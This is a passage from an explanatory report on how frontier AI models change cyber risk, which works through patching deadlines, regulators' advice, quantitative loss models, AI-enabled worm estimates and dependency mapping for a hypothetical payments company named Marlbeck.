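For each flaw, the clock counts the days from the flaw's appearance in a public catalogue, where it gets a CVE number, to its earliest known exploit. If the exploit came first, the result is negative and the clock counts the flaw as a zero-day. One large negative gap can pull the average below zero even if attackers exploited most of the flaws only after publication. For example, gaps of −30, 1, 2 and 10 days have an average of about −4 days. The clock also publishes medians, for which it treats negative gaps as zero. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is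 Ticking* reports medians of 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021.

Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, found several faults in this method. Jericho works on a rival commercial database, VulnDB, and so has an interest in the matter, but most of the criticisms are easy to check:

- **The end date has two definitions.** In one place the clock measures the time until someone confirms an attack, and in another the time until an exploit is available. Attack code can be available for months before anyone uses it.
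- **The start date is often late.** A flaw may become public in its maker's own notice well before it gets a catalogue entry. The clock then shows a shorter gap than defenders really had, and can count an ordinary flaw as a zero-day. For 2024 the clock showed 320 zero-days, and VulnDB had 89.
- **The early years are thin.** Hardly anyone kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018, so researchers had to piece together much of the record afterwards.

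The average for the most recent year may also be too low. If the clock groups flaws by the year they became public, a flaw disclosed in January 2026 and first exploited in 2028 belongs in the 2026 average but cannot be counted yet. In April 2026, no flaw from that year could have shown a gap of more than about a hundred days, while flaws from 2018 have had eight years to produce long gaps. Some of the fall would therefore appear even if attackers had not sped up.

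The clock also covers only flaws with a catalogue number and a known exploit, about 3,500 of them in March 2026. Because it omits flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, "20 hours" is not the time before attackers use a typical flaw. It also misses secret attacks and flaws without a catalogue number. VulnDB lists more than 100,000 such uncatalogued flaws, and attackers have used over 800 of them.

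A narrower measure avoids some of these problems. The security company VulnCheck counted 884 flaws for which it first saw evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had exploited nearly 30% of them on or before the day the catalogue entry appeared, up from 24%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity cautions that not all of these were zero-days, because some makers had already published a notice. This measure also shows attackers getting faster, but the change is much smaller than a fall from years to hours.

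Marlbeck can conclude that a 30-day patching deadline for internet-facing systems is too slow, because attackers exploit some flaws within hours and a company can't know beforehand which ones. The figures don't justify the same urgency for every patch on every machine. They also don't support the clock's forecast of an average of one minute in 2028, which extends a curve that faults in the data have made steeper.

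### What regulators ask of boards

A payments company also has to satisfy its regulators. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has published an advisory on frontier models, as have the markets regulator ASIC and Australia's signals agency. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Australian regulators expect directors to understand AI and cyber security well enough to set a direction and challenge what managers tell them. They also expect the board to decide how much risk the company will accept, and not to leave that decision to the security team.

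HSF Kramer's own advice is calmer than the agencies'. The firm tells clients to act with urgency but sees no need for a "knee jerk" change of priorities, since most attackers still use stolen passwords and deception. It expects a wave of patches as software makers use AI on their products. It also suggests that clients reopen contracts with software suppliers to settle who pays after a breach and how soon a supplier must report one. Marlbeck may find new contract terms as valuable as any technical measure, because it cannot patch a supplier's systems itself.

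In the UK, the NCSC has said that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, and that organisations may need to review risks they once accepted. If Marlbeck were British, its directors would have to look again at the Moderate rating for an attack on the ledger and backups. The Five Eyes agencies similarly tell boards to reassess long-standing trade-offs. KBY Technologies expects boards to start asking how long their company takes to patch its internet-facing systems after the maker releases a fix. This is a useful measure because directors can track it from one meeting to the next, but it doesn't cover attacks that don't need an unpatched flaw.

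### The defenders' window

Developers of frontier models also give a more hopeful reason to hurry. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, published on 27 August 2026, describes a "defenders' window". AI can already help defenders find and fix weaknesses that have built up over many years. Attackers will soon have equally capable models, but until then defenders can remove many of the flaws those models would find.

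The argument depends on defenders getting the best models first. Anthropic tried to arrange this in April with Project Glasswing. It kept Mythos from general release and let major software makers use it to look for flaws in their own products. If a software maker finds and fixes a flaw before anyone else knows of it, the fix protects every customer who installs it. That can be thousands of companies, which an attacker would have to break into one at a time.

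However, the window is more useful at some stages than at others. In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that AI favours attackers for now, and Martin (2026) sets out his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI agent gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or fails, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent often cannot tell whether it has succeeded, and its mistakes damage the systems it is supposed to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

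The two views are compatible up to a point. A software maker can test a fix on spare machines for as long as necessary, so AI can speed up its work considerably. Marlbeck has to install that fix on a system while it is moving money. So the window may be wide for the maker but narrow for the company running the software. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, so a customer that is slow to install it may be worse off than before its release.

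Some of the letter's signatories stand to gain from this argument. The letter recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems, and OpenAI sells both. About a week later, OpenAI repeated the argument in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which announces a programme to give defenders AI tools. Security vendors also signed the letter, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) notes, but so did banks and insurers, which would be buying the tools and paying for the breaches. These interests are a reason for Marlbeck to separate the claim that time is short, which the agencies also make, from the claim that it should spend that time using a frontier model. The argument could still be right, but some of the work, such as taking a disused portal off the internet, requires no AI.

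### When a patch causes the outage

Security changes sometimes break things. Chismon gives the examples of a patch that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. He adds that some directors would see little difference between such an outage and an attack.

The risk of a disruptive patch grows with the number of patches. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates in the months after the Five Eyes statement, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On that evidence, a director could reasonably have asked whether hurried patches threatened the business more than attackers did. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks, which weakens the argument that hurried patches are the greater threat, though a bad patch is still as disruptive as before.

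Those who want faster patching have three replies. CSA Singapore recommends shortening the approval process and testing patches beforehand on isolated systems, so that organisations save time on paperwork rather than testing. OpenAI's letter says that if a patch would disrupt an essential service, the organisation should use compensating controls (other protections that make the flaw harder to reach) and check that they work. The Cloud Security Alliance tells organisations to reconsider how much downtime they will accept for repairs, now that waiting has become more dangerous.

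Together, these replies suggest different deadlines for different systems. Marlbeck might work as follows:

| System | Cost of a bad patch | Deadline | Protection in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote login for staff | Staff work from the office for a day | 12 hours | Switch it off if an attack begins |
| Public website | Customers see an error page | 24 hours | Filter suspicious traffic |
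| Ledger | Payments stop | 5 days, after a full test | Block every connection except those that payments need |

The ledger is Marlbeck's most valuable system but gets the slowest patch. This is reasonable only if the temporary block keeps attackers away, so Marlbeck should test the block as carefully as the patch. If an intruder could get round the block through the identity system, five days would be too long and the company might do better to accept a short stoppage.

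### Flaws that have no patch

Faster patching does not help against a zero-day, and in the autonomous and extreme cases the attacker may be able to find new ones on demand.

The agencies reply that only one of their five measures is about patching. Others work without anyone knowing the flaw in advance. When Marlbeck removes its old supplier portal from the internet, it puts every flaw in the portal out of reach from there, including those that nobody has found. Dividing up the network makes it harder for an intruder who gets into one part to reach the rest. Limits on outgoing traffic can stop stolen data from leaving and cut an intruder off from instructions.

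The reply is good but incomplete. Marlbeck cannot take its payment gateway offline, because banks and shops have to reach it, and a zero-day there would let an attacker in however well the company had cleared away everything else. The tools that divide the network and check logins are also software with undiscovered flaws. Once an attacker got past them, Marlbeck would depend on noticing the intruder and restoring what they had damaged.

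The "Mythos-ready" briefing is weakest on preparing for incidents. SecurityWeek found no mention of backups in it, and thought this surprising because some of the extra attackers may want to destroy data, not just steal it. The Five Eyes agencies ask for fast recovery and the NCSC asks for tested backups, but both put these at the end of their lists. Preparing for incidents is the only one of the five measures that still helps after the other four have failed, so Marlbeck should begin it in the same week as the patching.

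## Calculating the expected loss

Even if Marlbeck starts work on patching and recovery in the same week, its directors must decide how much to spend on each, and whether the money would do more good against card fraud or a flood at the data centre. They can't compare those risks while one is rated "Very High" on a security scale and another is a sum in the accounts. Advocates of quantitative methods recommend that the company estimate every risk in pounds a year.

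The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes a standard called *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*, which analysts can use to state cyber risk in the same economic terms as an organisation's other risks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation SaferAI, argue for quantifying AI risks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They point to aviation, where US rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They also think numbers make forecasters easier to correct. A forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is plainly wrong if damage stays level, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is hard to refute.

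Numbers would also help with a problem in NIST's grid, which gave the same Low likelihood to gangs with today's skills and to a powerful model whose owner has no interest in Marlbeck. Suppose the gangs try twice a year and succeed 2% of the time, while the model's owner tries once in 20 years and succeeds 80% of the time. Both work out at 0.04 successes a year, but the assessor can now see that the gangs' figure is low because most attempts fail, and the owner's because attempts are rare. If the owner became interested and tried twice a year, the figure would rise fortyfold, to 1.6.

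### How FAIR breaks down a loss

The usual framework for such estimates is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines risk as the probable frequency and probable size of future losses. The frequency is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Both of these have further parts:

- The number of attempts depends on how often attackers come into contact with the asset and how likely they are to act when they do. That likelihood depends on the gain they expect, the effort involved and the risk of capture.
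- The chance of success is the chance that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the controls.

Analysts can stop at whichever level suits their data. According to The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020), they need separate estimates of contact and action only if a new control would change one of them or a decision-maker asks for the breakdown. Marlbeck could instead count serious attempts in its incident records.

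FAIR rates capability as a percentile, so a control at the 80th percentile should resist 80% of attackers. This works if the population of attackers changes slowly. If a cheap model raised thousands of mediocre attackers to expert level, the same control might resist only 30%. The analyst could enter the new percentile, but FAIR provides no way to determine it.

The Open Group also assumes that the factors are independent. A capable model breaks this assumption because it makes attacks more likely to succeed and also reduces the effort they require, which tempts more people to try. An analyst who raised only the success rate would underestimate the loss.

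On the other side of the calculation, FAIR has six forms of loss. Some losses are immediate, and others follow when customers, regulators or shareholders react. The Open Group's own example is a payments processor that pays to recover from a breach and then faces a lawsuit from consumers who suffered card fraud. For an attack that alters the ledger and destroys the backups, Marlbeck's finance department might estimate:

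| Form of loss | What it covers at Marlbeck | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Fees lost while payments stop | £9m |
| Response | Investigators, lawyers and overtime | £4m |
| Replacement | Covering false payments and rebuilding systems | £6m |
| Fines and judgments | Penalties and compensation | £5m |
| Competitive advantage | Stolen trade secrets | £0 |
| Reputation | Customers who leave | £6m |
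| Total | | £30m |

Multiplying attempts, success rate and loss gives the expected annual loss, which is an average over many imagined years. Because single figures don't show how unsure the analyst is, FAIR analysts enter ranges. Marlbeck's might be 0.5 to 5 attempts a year, a success rate of 0.5% to 8%, and a loss of £10m to £90m. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. The lowest possible result is £25,000 and the highest is £36m, with most results well inside those limits. The analyst can then report the average and how often the result exceeds a threshold such as £10m.

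The Open Group prefers a wide range that contains the truth to a narrow one that misses it, but a range can be too wide to use. It gives the example of estimating a Boeing 787's wingspan at between 1 and 1,000 feet, which is accurate but doesn't help someone building a hangar. An honest range for an untested model's success rate might be 1% to 90%, which is also too wide to use.

### From benchmark scores to losses

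FAIR defines the numbers Marlbeck needs but doesn't cover how AI changes them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (December 2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate those changes from AI test scores. Their method calculates how much attackers' use of AI would add to economic damage worldwide.

They began by choosing nine scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They favoured attacks that were already common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI, and dropped near-duplicates. The attackers fall into five tiers devised at RAND, a US research organisation:

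| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing that diverts invoice payments |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords; theft of passwords for resale |
| About ten professionals with up to $1m | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against a small firm; ransomware against a large firm |
| Leading state hacking organisations | Sabotage of small infrastructure; sabotage of large infrastructure |
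| The most capable states | Espionage |

Marlbeck's closest match is ransomware against a large firm, which the team defines as having many hundreds to a few thousand employees.

Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the team divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods with 14 categories. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the team multiplied the steps' chances together. A little help at every step can therefore nearly double the overall rate. For example, in an attack with five steps, raising each step's chance from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance from 33% to 59%.

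The team then estimated baselines, meaning the levels of risk if attackers had no useful AI. It took figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly covering a few years before AI was common among attackers. An outside expert reviewed each baseline.

The team then chose two benchmarks to measure AI ability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles and lists the fastest human team's time for each. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and measured a model's ability by the hardest one it could solve.

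Nobody has data on how an AI's ability to solve a given puzzle affects crime, so the team approached 43 experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and revised them. One scenario required 50 such estimates from each person, so the experts covered only ransomware against a small firm. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

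The team combined all this in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which each link shows how one quantity depends on another. The benchmark score affects the number of attackers, the damage and the chance of success at each step. The chance for each step also assumes that the attacker got through the one before. Finally, the team ran a Monte Carlo simulation much like FAIR's. In each run, the computer took every value from the same expert, so that a pessimist's guesses stayed together instead of being averaged with other experts' guesses.

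### What drove the increase

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best available in October 2025, when the leading scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task. The 2025 level raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. The hypothetical level raised it further.

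The main cause of the rise varied by scenario. AI brought in more attackers in some and improved their success rate or increased the damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, because in Claude's explanations police attention and a lack of infrastructure would still limit it. Among the attack stages, AI helped most with getting into the network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. It also helped with moving between machines and gaining higher privileges, but the pattern across stages varied a lot between scenarios.

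In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against a large firm, the 2025 level of AI lowered the estimated loss. The team suggests two reasons. Claude described current tools as more of a hindrance than a help to these attackers. It also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded some of the very large losses that raise an average. The second reason is a flaw in the estimate and doesn't reflect what AI can do. Marlbeck therefore has little reason to be reassured by the result, even though one of the two scenarios is the closest to its own.

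The estimates were very uncertain. For ransomware against a small firm, the one scenario with both human and AI estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the factors were multiplied, the increase in total risk based on the experts' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on Claude's. The experts also disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder, so they were least certain about the most capable AI, the case Marlbeck needs to plan for. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on one would not have removed it.

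Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and think the comparisons are more useful. They also left out any improvement in defences, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian networks as a way that developers and governments could decide when the cyber risk from an AI model has become intolerable. They object that developers' current thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, and often don't specify whether its user is a novice or an expert. As an example, they break phishing down into measurable parts, but they don't estimate the loss or propose a threshold.

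The most useful part for Marlbeck is the method of updating. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past observations, with a larger number for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks 10% of attacks on the identity system would succeed, and Marlbeck gives this opinion the weight of 20 observations, two of them successes. The company then tests the system with ten attacks by a new model, and four succeed. The combined total is six successes in 30, so the estimate rises to 20%. If Marlbeck had given the expert's opinion the weight of 100 observations, the estimate would have risen only to about 13%. The size of the change therefore depends partly on Marlbeck's judgement of how much weight the expert deserves.

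Jackson and colleagues prefer these networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say usually needs established historical data. The SaferAI team used both and filled gaps in the data with expert opinion, so missing data doesn't rule out simulation. More usefully, Jackson and colleagues warn that someone has to revise the links as well as the numbers when attackers change their methods, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate a threat to sell products. They also suggest testing a network by giving it only the data from before a known incident and checking whether it predicts the incident.

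### GovAI's model of AI-enabled worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses a much simpler model for a single type of attack. The report is for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and the report covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, caused about $1bn and $10bn of damage respectively. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April.

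Halstead and Righetti conclude from this and other evidence that the hardest part of making such a worm is the exploit. What they call an "elite exploit" needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code with high privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. If AI could write one, many more people could release a destructive worm.

The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the strongest states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that members are capable of a major worm attack by the chance that at least one of them is willing. It then calculates the chance that no class attacks and subtracts it from 100%. If there were only two classes, with chances of 10% and 20%, the chance of an attack would be 28% rather than 30%, because adding the two would double-count the years in which both attacked. Multiplying the chance of an attack by the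 damage gives the expected loss. The model covers only the first major worm, since that attack might change the chance of later ones by leading to better defences or inspiring imitators.

One analysis uses the historical record to estimate a chance of about 13% a year that a worm causes at least $1bn of damage, and expected damage of roughly $1bn a year. It then assumes that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and that anyone can download the AI without safeguards. Under these assumptions, expected damage from the first major worm rises by between about $1bn and $10bn a year. The uncertainty is large, with the top of each 90% range ten to a hundred times the bottom.

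As a check, they asked cyber security experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to estimate the risk directly. These are the median answers for 2026, with the first row worked out from the increases they report:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10bn or more, with no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
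| The same chance if AI can help write elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with no further AI progress | $15bn | $10bn |
| The same damage if AI can help write elite exploits | $67bn | $33bn |

Halstead and Righetti find the $15bn and $10bn figures implausible because they are about ten times what past attacks suggest. The groups agree more closely on the size of the increase, which is between threefold and fivefold in every column. The sample was small, though, with 13 superforecasters and eight experts in the first round, and four experts in the second.

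The survey also became outdated quickly. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic later tested Claude Mythos on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. Halstead and Righetti now think both forecasts look conservative, and they cannot rule out that a freely downloadable model as good as Mythos would reach the assumed level.

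Their figures may leave out part of the risk, because they exclude worms that use AI to change their own code as they spread. Researchers demonstrated an AI-driven worm in a laboratory in June. In Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026), the security specialist Gary McGraw says that even small, freely available models are now good enough to direct one. If he is right, a worm may not need an elite exploit, because this kind looks for any flaw it can use instead of relying on a particular one, as traditional worms do.

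Marlbeck has to estimate its own share of a global figure. Suppose the chance of a $10bn worm is between 15% and 41% a year, and Marlbeck has a 5% chance of losing its ledger and backups when one spreads. If that loss would cost £30m, the expected loss is between about £0.2m and £0.6m a year. The 5% is a guess, but the calculation is still worth doing because a worm can reach a company that no attacker would have targeted.

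### Marlbeck's expected loss in three cases

For attacks aimed at Marlbeck itself, the assessor can do the same sum for each of the three assumed levels of AI:

| Case | Serious attempts a year | Chance each succeeds | Loss from a success | Expected annual loss | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 2 | 2% | £30m | £1.2m | 4% |
| Autonomous | 6 | 10% | £30m | £18m | 47% |
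| Extreme | 6 | 40% | £30m | £72m | 95% |

She calculates the last column by subtracting the chance that every attempt fails from 100%. In the autonomous case, each of the six attempts has a 90% chance of failing, so there is a 53% chance that all six fail and a 47% chance that at least one succeeds.

Some of these inputs are much more reliable than others. The £30m comes from Marlbeck's own accounts and contracts, although it is probably too low for an attacker who also takes the signing keys. The two attempts a year come from its incident records. The 2% is less reliable, because it implies that Marlbeck would lose its ledger only about once in 25 years, and the company has no such loss on record to check the figure against. The six attempts, the 10% and the 40% are guesses. The definition of the extreme case doesn't specify how often a model would get through Marlbeck's defences. If the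 rate were 20% instead of 40%, the expected loss would be £36m, and at 80% it would be £144m.

The £72m figure also assumes an average of 2.4 successful attacks a year at £30m each, even though a company of Marlbeck's size might not survive the first. If the assessor counts only the first success, as GovAI's model does, the expected loss falls to about £29m. But if that attack would close the company, £30m is too low an estimate of the damage.

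If the directors want one figure instead of three, they have to decide how likely each case is. If they choose 80% for assisted, 18% for autonomous and 2% for extreme, the expected loss is £5.6m. With 60%, 30% and 10%, it is £13.3m. The figure they would base a budget on more than doubles, and they have little evidence for preferring either set of probabilities.

Marlbeck can also work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Suppose its directors will accept no more than a 1% chance a year of losing the ledger. With six attempts a year, each must have less than about a one in 600 chance of success. Marlbeck could not confirm by testing that it had met this target, because even a hundred failed test attacks would be consistent with a much higher success rate.

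### Where the figures are weakest

A benchmark cannot distinguish between models that solve all of its tasks. In the SaferAI models, an AI that can barely complete the hardest task gets the same estimate as one that is far more capable. The puzzles in Cybench and the software flaws in BountyBench also do not include a security team that notices the attack and responds, so a perfect score could not distinguish the autonomous case from the extreme one.

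Murray and colleagues reply that they chose benchmarks that AI was still far from solving. They add that the main alternative, an experiment that compares attackers with and without AI, can test only existing AI, whereas experts can estimate what it would mean for a future model to solve a task that none has solved yet. This is a good answer while unsolved tasks remain. Once AI has solved them, someone has to find a harder benchmark and question the experts again, which takes weeks or months. OpenAI went from planning for a High model to declaring a Critical one in about nine months. Murray's team hopes that AI-generated estimates will speed up the work, but so far Claude's estimates have fallen further below the experts' as the tasks got harder.

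Another problem is that an expected loss doesn't show whether attacks share a cause. The 95% in Marlbeck's extreme case assumes that the six attempts are independent. If all six instead rely on the same zero-day in the identity system, either all of them work or none does. The chance of at least one success then falls from 95% to 40%, but a bad year brings six successes. The expected loss is £72m in both cases, although the directors would surely want to know which one they faced.

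The same zero-day could also hit hundreds of companies in one week. Marlbeck's £30m figure depends on hiring investigators and engineers straight away. If every firm needed them at once and Marlbeck's payments stopped for three times as long, the lost fees would rise from £9m to £27m and the total to £48m. Losses in such events can depend on luck. Halstead and Righetti write that NotPetya nearly wiped all the data of the shipping company Maersk, which kept one vital backup server only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected it.

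The modellers have partial answers. The worm model describes exactly this sort of event, and its damage figures cover the whole economy. Murray and colleagues say that the benchmark score in their network captures some of the connection between attack steps, because a better AI improves many steps at once. They accept that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly and recommend modelling them separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss to an average. Marlbeck could now report the chance of losing more than £30m in a year alongside the expected loss.

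The most serious weakness is that the experts have no comparable past to learn from. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study of the same approach, acknowledges that AI-enabled cyber attacks lack precedent, so early models must rely heavily on expert judgement. That judgement can be erratic. In the SaferAI study, one expert's estimate for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the figure without AI, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. A completely new kind of attack is even harder to estimate because its baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Murray and colleagues say such attacks need a different approach from theirs.

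They defend the use of experts by pointing out that the nuclear industry also relies on structured expert judgement where data are scarce. But nuclear engineers estimate failures in reactors whose design they know, while these experts were judging models that nobody had built. Halstead and Righetti argue, more modestly, that people who refuse to give numbers still act on intuitions about the risk, and those intuitions can be just as biased. A number at least shows where people disagree. Marlbeck's head of security and its finance director might both call an attack on the ledger "likely to succeed", then find that one means 30% and the other 80%. At six attempts a year and £30m per successful attack, the expected annual loss would be £54m on the first estimate and £144m on the second.

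## Starting from the losses that could not be survived

Marlbeck's head of security and finance director disagree about how likely an attack on the ledger is to succeed, but they would probably agree about what losing the ledger would do to the company. Across her three assumed cases, the assessor varied only the number of attempts and the chance of success, and kept the loss at £30m. Some planners therefore decide what to protect first by assuming that the attacker can get in and ranking events by consequence alone.

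Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, use "assume breach" as a planning rule. They start from the assumption that if a skilled and determined attacker targets a critical system, the network "can and will be penetrated". In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) assume that the attacker already has access and every password, understands the equipment, and has the necessary tools and expertise.

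The advantage for Marlbeck is that its ranking would change only if its own business or systems did, even if a developer announced a stronger model. The rule is also stricter than NIST's 2012 guide, which lets an organisation drop an event if it knows of no adversary capable of it. Freeman and colleagues drop an event only if no cyber attack could cause it. But assuming a breach is not evidence that one is coming, which matters when Marlbeck decides how much to spend.

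### Mapping what the mission depends on

To rank consequences, an organisation needs to know which systems its work depends on. MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis* is a process for finding them, and Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, describe a version for sites such as refineries and power networks. It brings together business owners, managers, administrators, operators, engineers and technicians, because often no single person knows everything that relies on a given machine. They draw a map with four levels:

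1. the organisation's objectives;
2. the tasks that support each objective;
3. the system functions that each task needs;
4. the assets that provide those functions.

The participants then weight each link by how badly the loss of the lower item would affect the one above it, on a scale from negligible loss to total mission failure. Analysts use the weights to rank the assets, and can also simulate the failure of several at once. The organisation can use the ranking to decide where to check security first.

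In a version for healthcare, MITRE (2021) advises users to read the map downwards for dependencies and upwards for impact. It says users confirm the crown jewels they already know about and find others they had not expected. Kertzner and colleagues mention an oil refinery where the method identified the systems most critical to keeping it running, but they don't report whether the refinery was safer afterwards.

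*Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018) sets out a similar method for NIST and is more specific about who does what. A project manager writes the procedure. A programme manager identifies the activities that the organisation's goals depend on, system designers identify the systems that those activities depend on, and engineers identify the components that those systems depend on. Each gives the items they identify a provisional level of criticality. The programme manager or a joint group then works back up from the components to the goals, looking for connections that were missed on the way down, and sets the final levels.

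Paulsen and colleagues also have the programme manager describe each activity in several states: stopped, impaired, normal, faster than normal, and doing something unintended. An analyst who considered only breakdowns would miss the possibility that a capable intruder might prefer to keep Marlbeck's payment system running and divert some of the money.

### The US programme for high value assets

The US government began its programme for high value assets in 2015. OMB's *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies* (2018), a memorandum from the White House budget office, gives an agency three possible reasons to put a system on its list:

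- its information is of high value to the government or its adversaries;
- the agency could not carry out its essential functions on time without it;
- it helps to keep the whole civilian government secure.

Senior officials for technology, security, finance and privacy work with the budget office and the Department of Homeland Security to divide resources among these systems. The budget office and the department can both add systems that an agency has left out.

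*BOD 18-02*, a compulsory order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets the routine. Each agency submits a ranked list, reviews it every quarter and confirms it at an annual meeting. Government assessors test selected systems, and the agency may not restrict when they test or which connected systems they include. The agency then has 30 days to fix any serious weakness, or to submit a signed plan for fixing it within a year. If an agency decides not to fix a weakness, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires its head to sign a letter accepting the risk, so that a named person is responsible for it.

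CISA's *Secure High Value Assets (HVAs)* encourages private owners of critical infrastructure to do much the same. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* that a new directive would have agencies plan first against the most devastating attacks, so CISA may soon put more weight on consequences.

### Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering

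Idaho National Laboratory's own method, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), starts from events instead of assets. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021), its staff carry out one form of it with organisations whose services are highly critical to national security. The team combines security specialists with engineers who know how the equipment works. It has four phases:

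1. **Rank the consequences.** The team lists events that would stop critical services, scores them by severity and takes a shortlist to the organisation's leaders for approval.
2. **Map the systems.** For each event on the shortlist, the team collects details of the equipment, people and suppliers involved.
3. **Plan the attack.** The team works out how an attacker could cause the event and what they would need to know. It looks for choke points, which are places that many routes to the target have in common.
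4. **Change the design.** The team proposes defences, and the leaders decide which to adopt.

In the fourth phase, Freeman and colleagues distinguish protections, which make the event impossible by cyber means, from mitigations, which help the organisation detect, contain or recover from an attack. In their example, a storage tank would overflow if an attacker took over its pump's controller. A separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power would prevent this however skilled the attacker was. Such defences are ideal against a model of unknown ability, but a payments company can use fewer of them because most of what it could lose is data.

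The documents from the second phase would make an excellent guide for an intruder. Freeman and colleagues want a plan for protecting them before anyone starts collecting them, but they think not collecting them would be more dangerous.

### Marlbeck's dependency map

Marlbeck's mission is to move money between shops and banks, correctly and on the same day. To draw its map, the company brings together the finance director, the head of payments, two ledger administrators, a network engineer and the manager of its supplier contracts. The map below leaves out the weights and combines some steps.

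| Task | What the task needs | Systems that provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept payments from shops | A working connection and a check on who is asking | Payment gateway at a cloud host, identity system |
| Record each payment | A correct, current record | Ledger, payment software, identity system |
| Instruct the banks | A signature that the banks accept | Signing keys, payment software, identity system |
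| Compare records with the banks each night | An accurate ledger and the banks' files | Ledger, file server, identity system |
| Recover after a failure | Clean copies and a way to restore them | Backups, backup controls, identity system |

The identity system appears in every row. If it fails, every task stops, and an intruder who controls it can act as any member of staff. CISA similarly advises that an organisation's central login system may itself be a high value asset if another high value asset relies on it.

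The backup controls are the server and accounts used to set which copies Marlbeck makes, keeps and deletes. Marlbeck had listed its backups as a crown jewel from the start, but an intruder who takes over the controls can delete every copy without having to find each one.

The software supplier is on the map because an administrator mentioned that its updates install automatically. The payment software can write to the ledger and request signatures, so a malicious update could do both without anyone on Marlbeck's staff making a mistake. The supplier therefore ranks beside the ledger and the signing keys, although Marlbeck doesn't own it and had never listed it as an asset.

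### How long payments could stop

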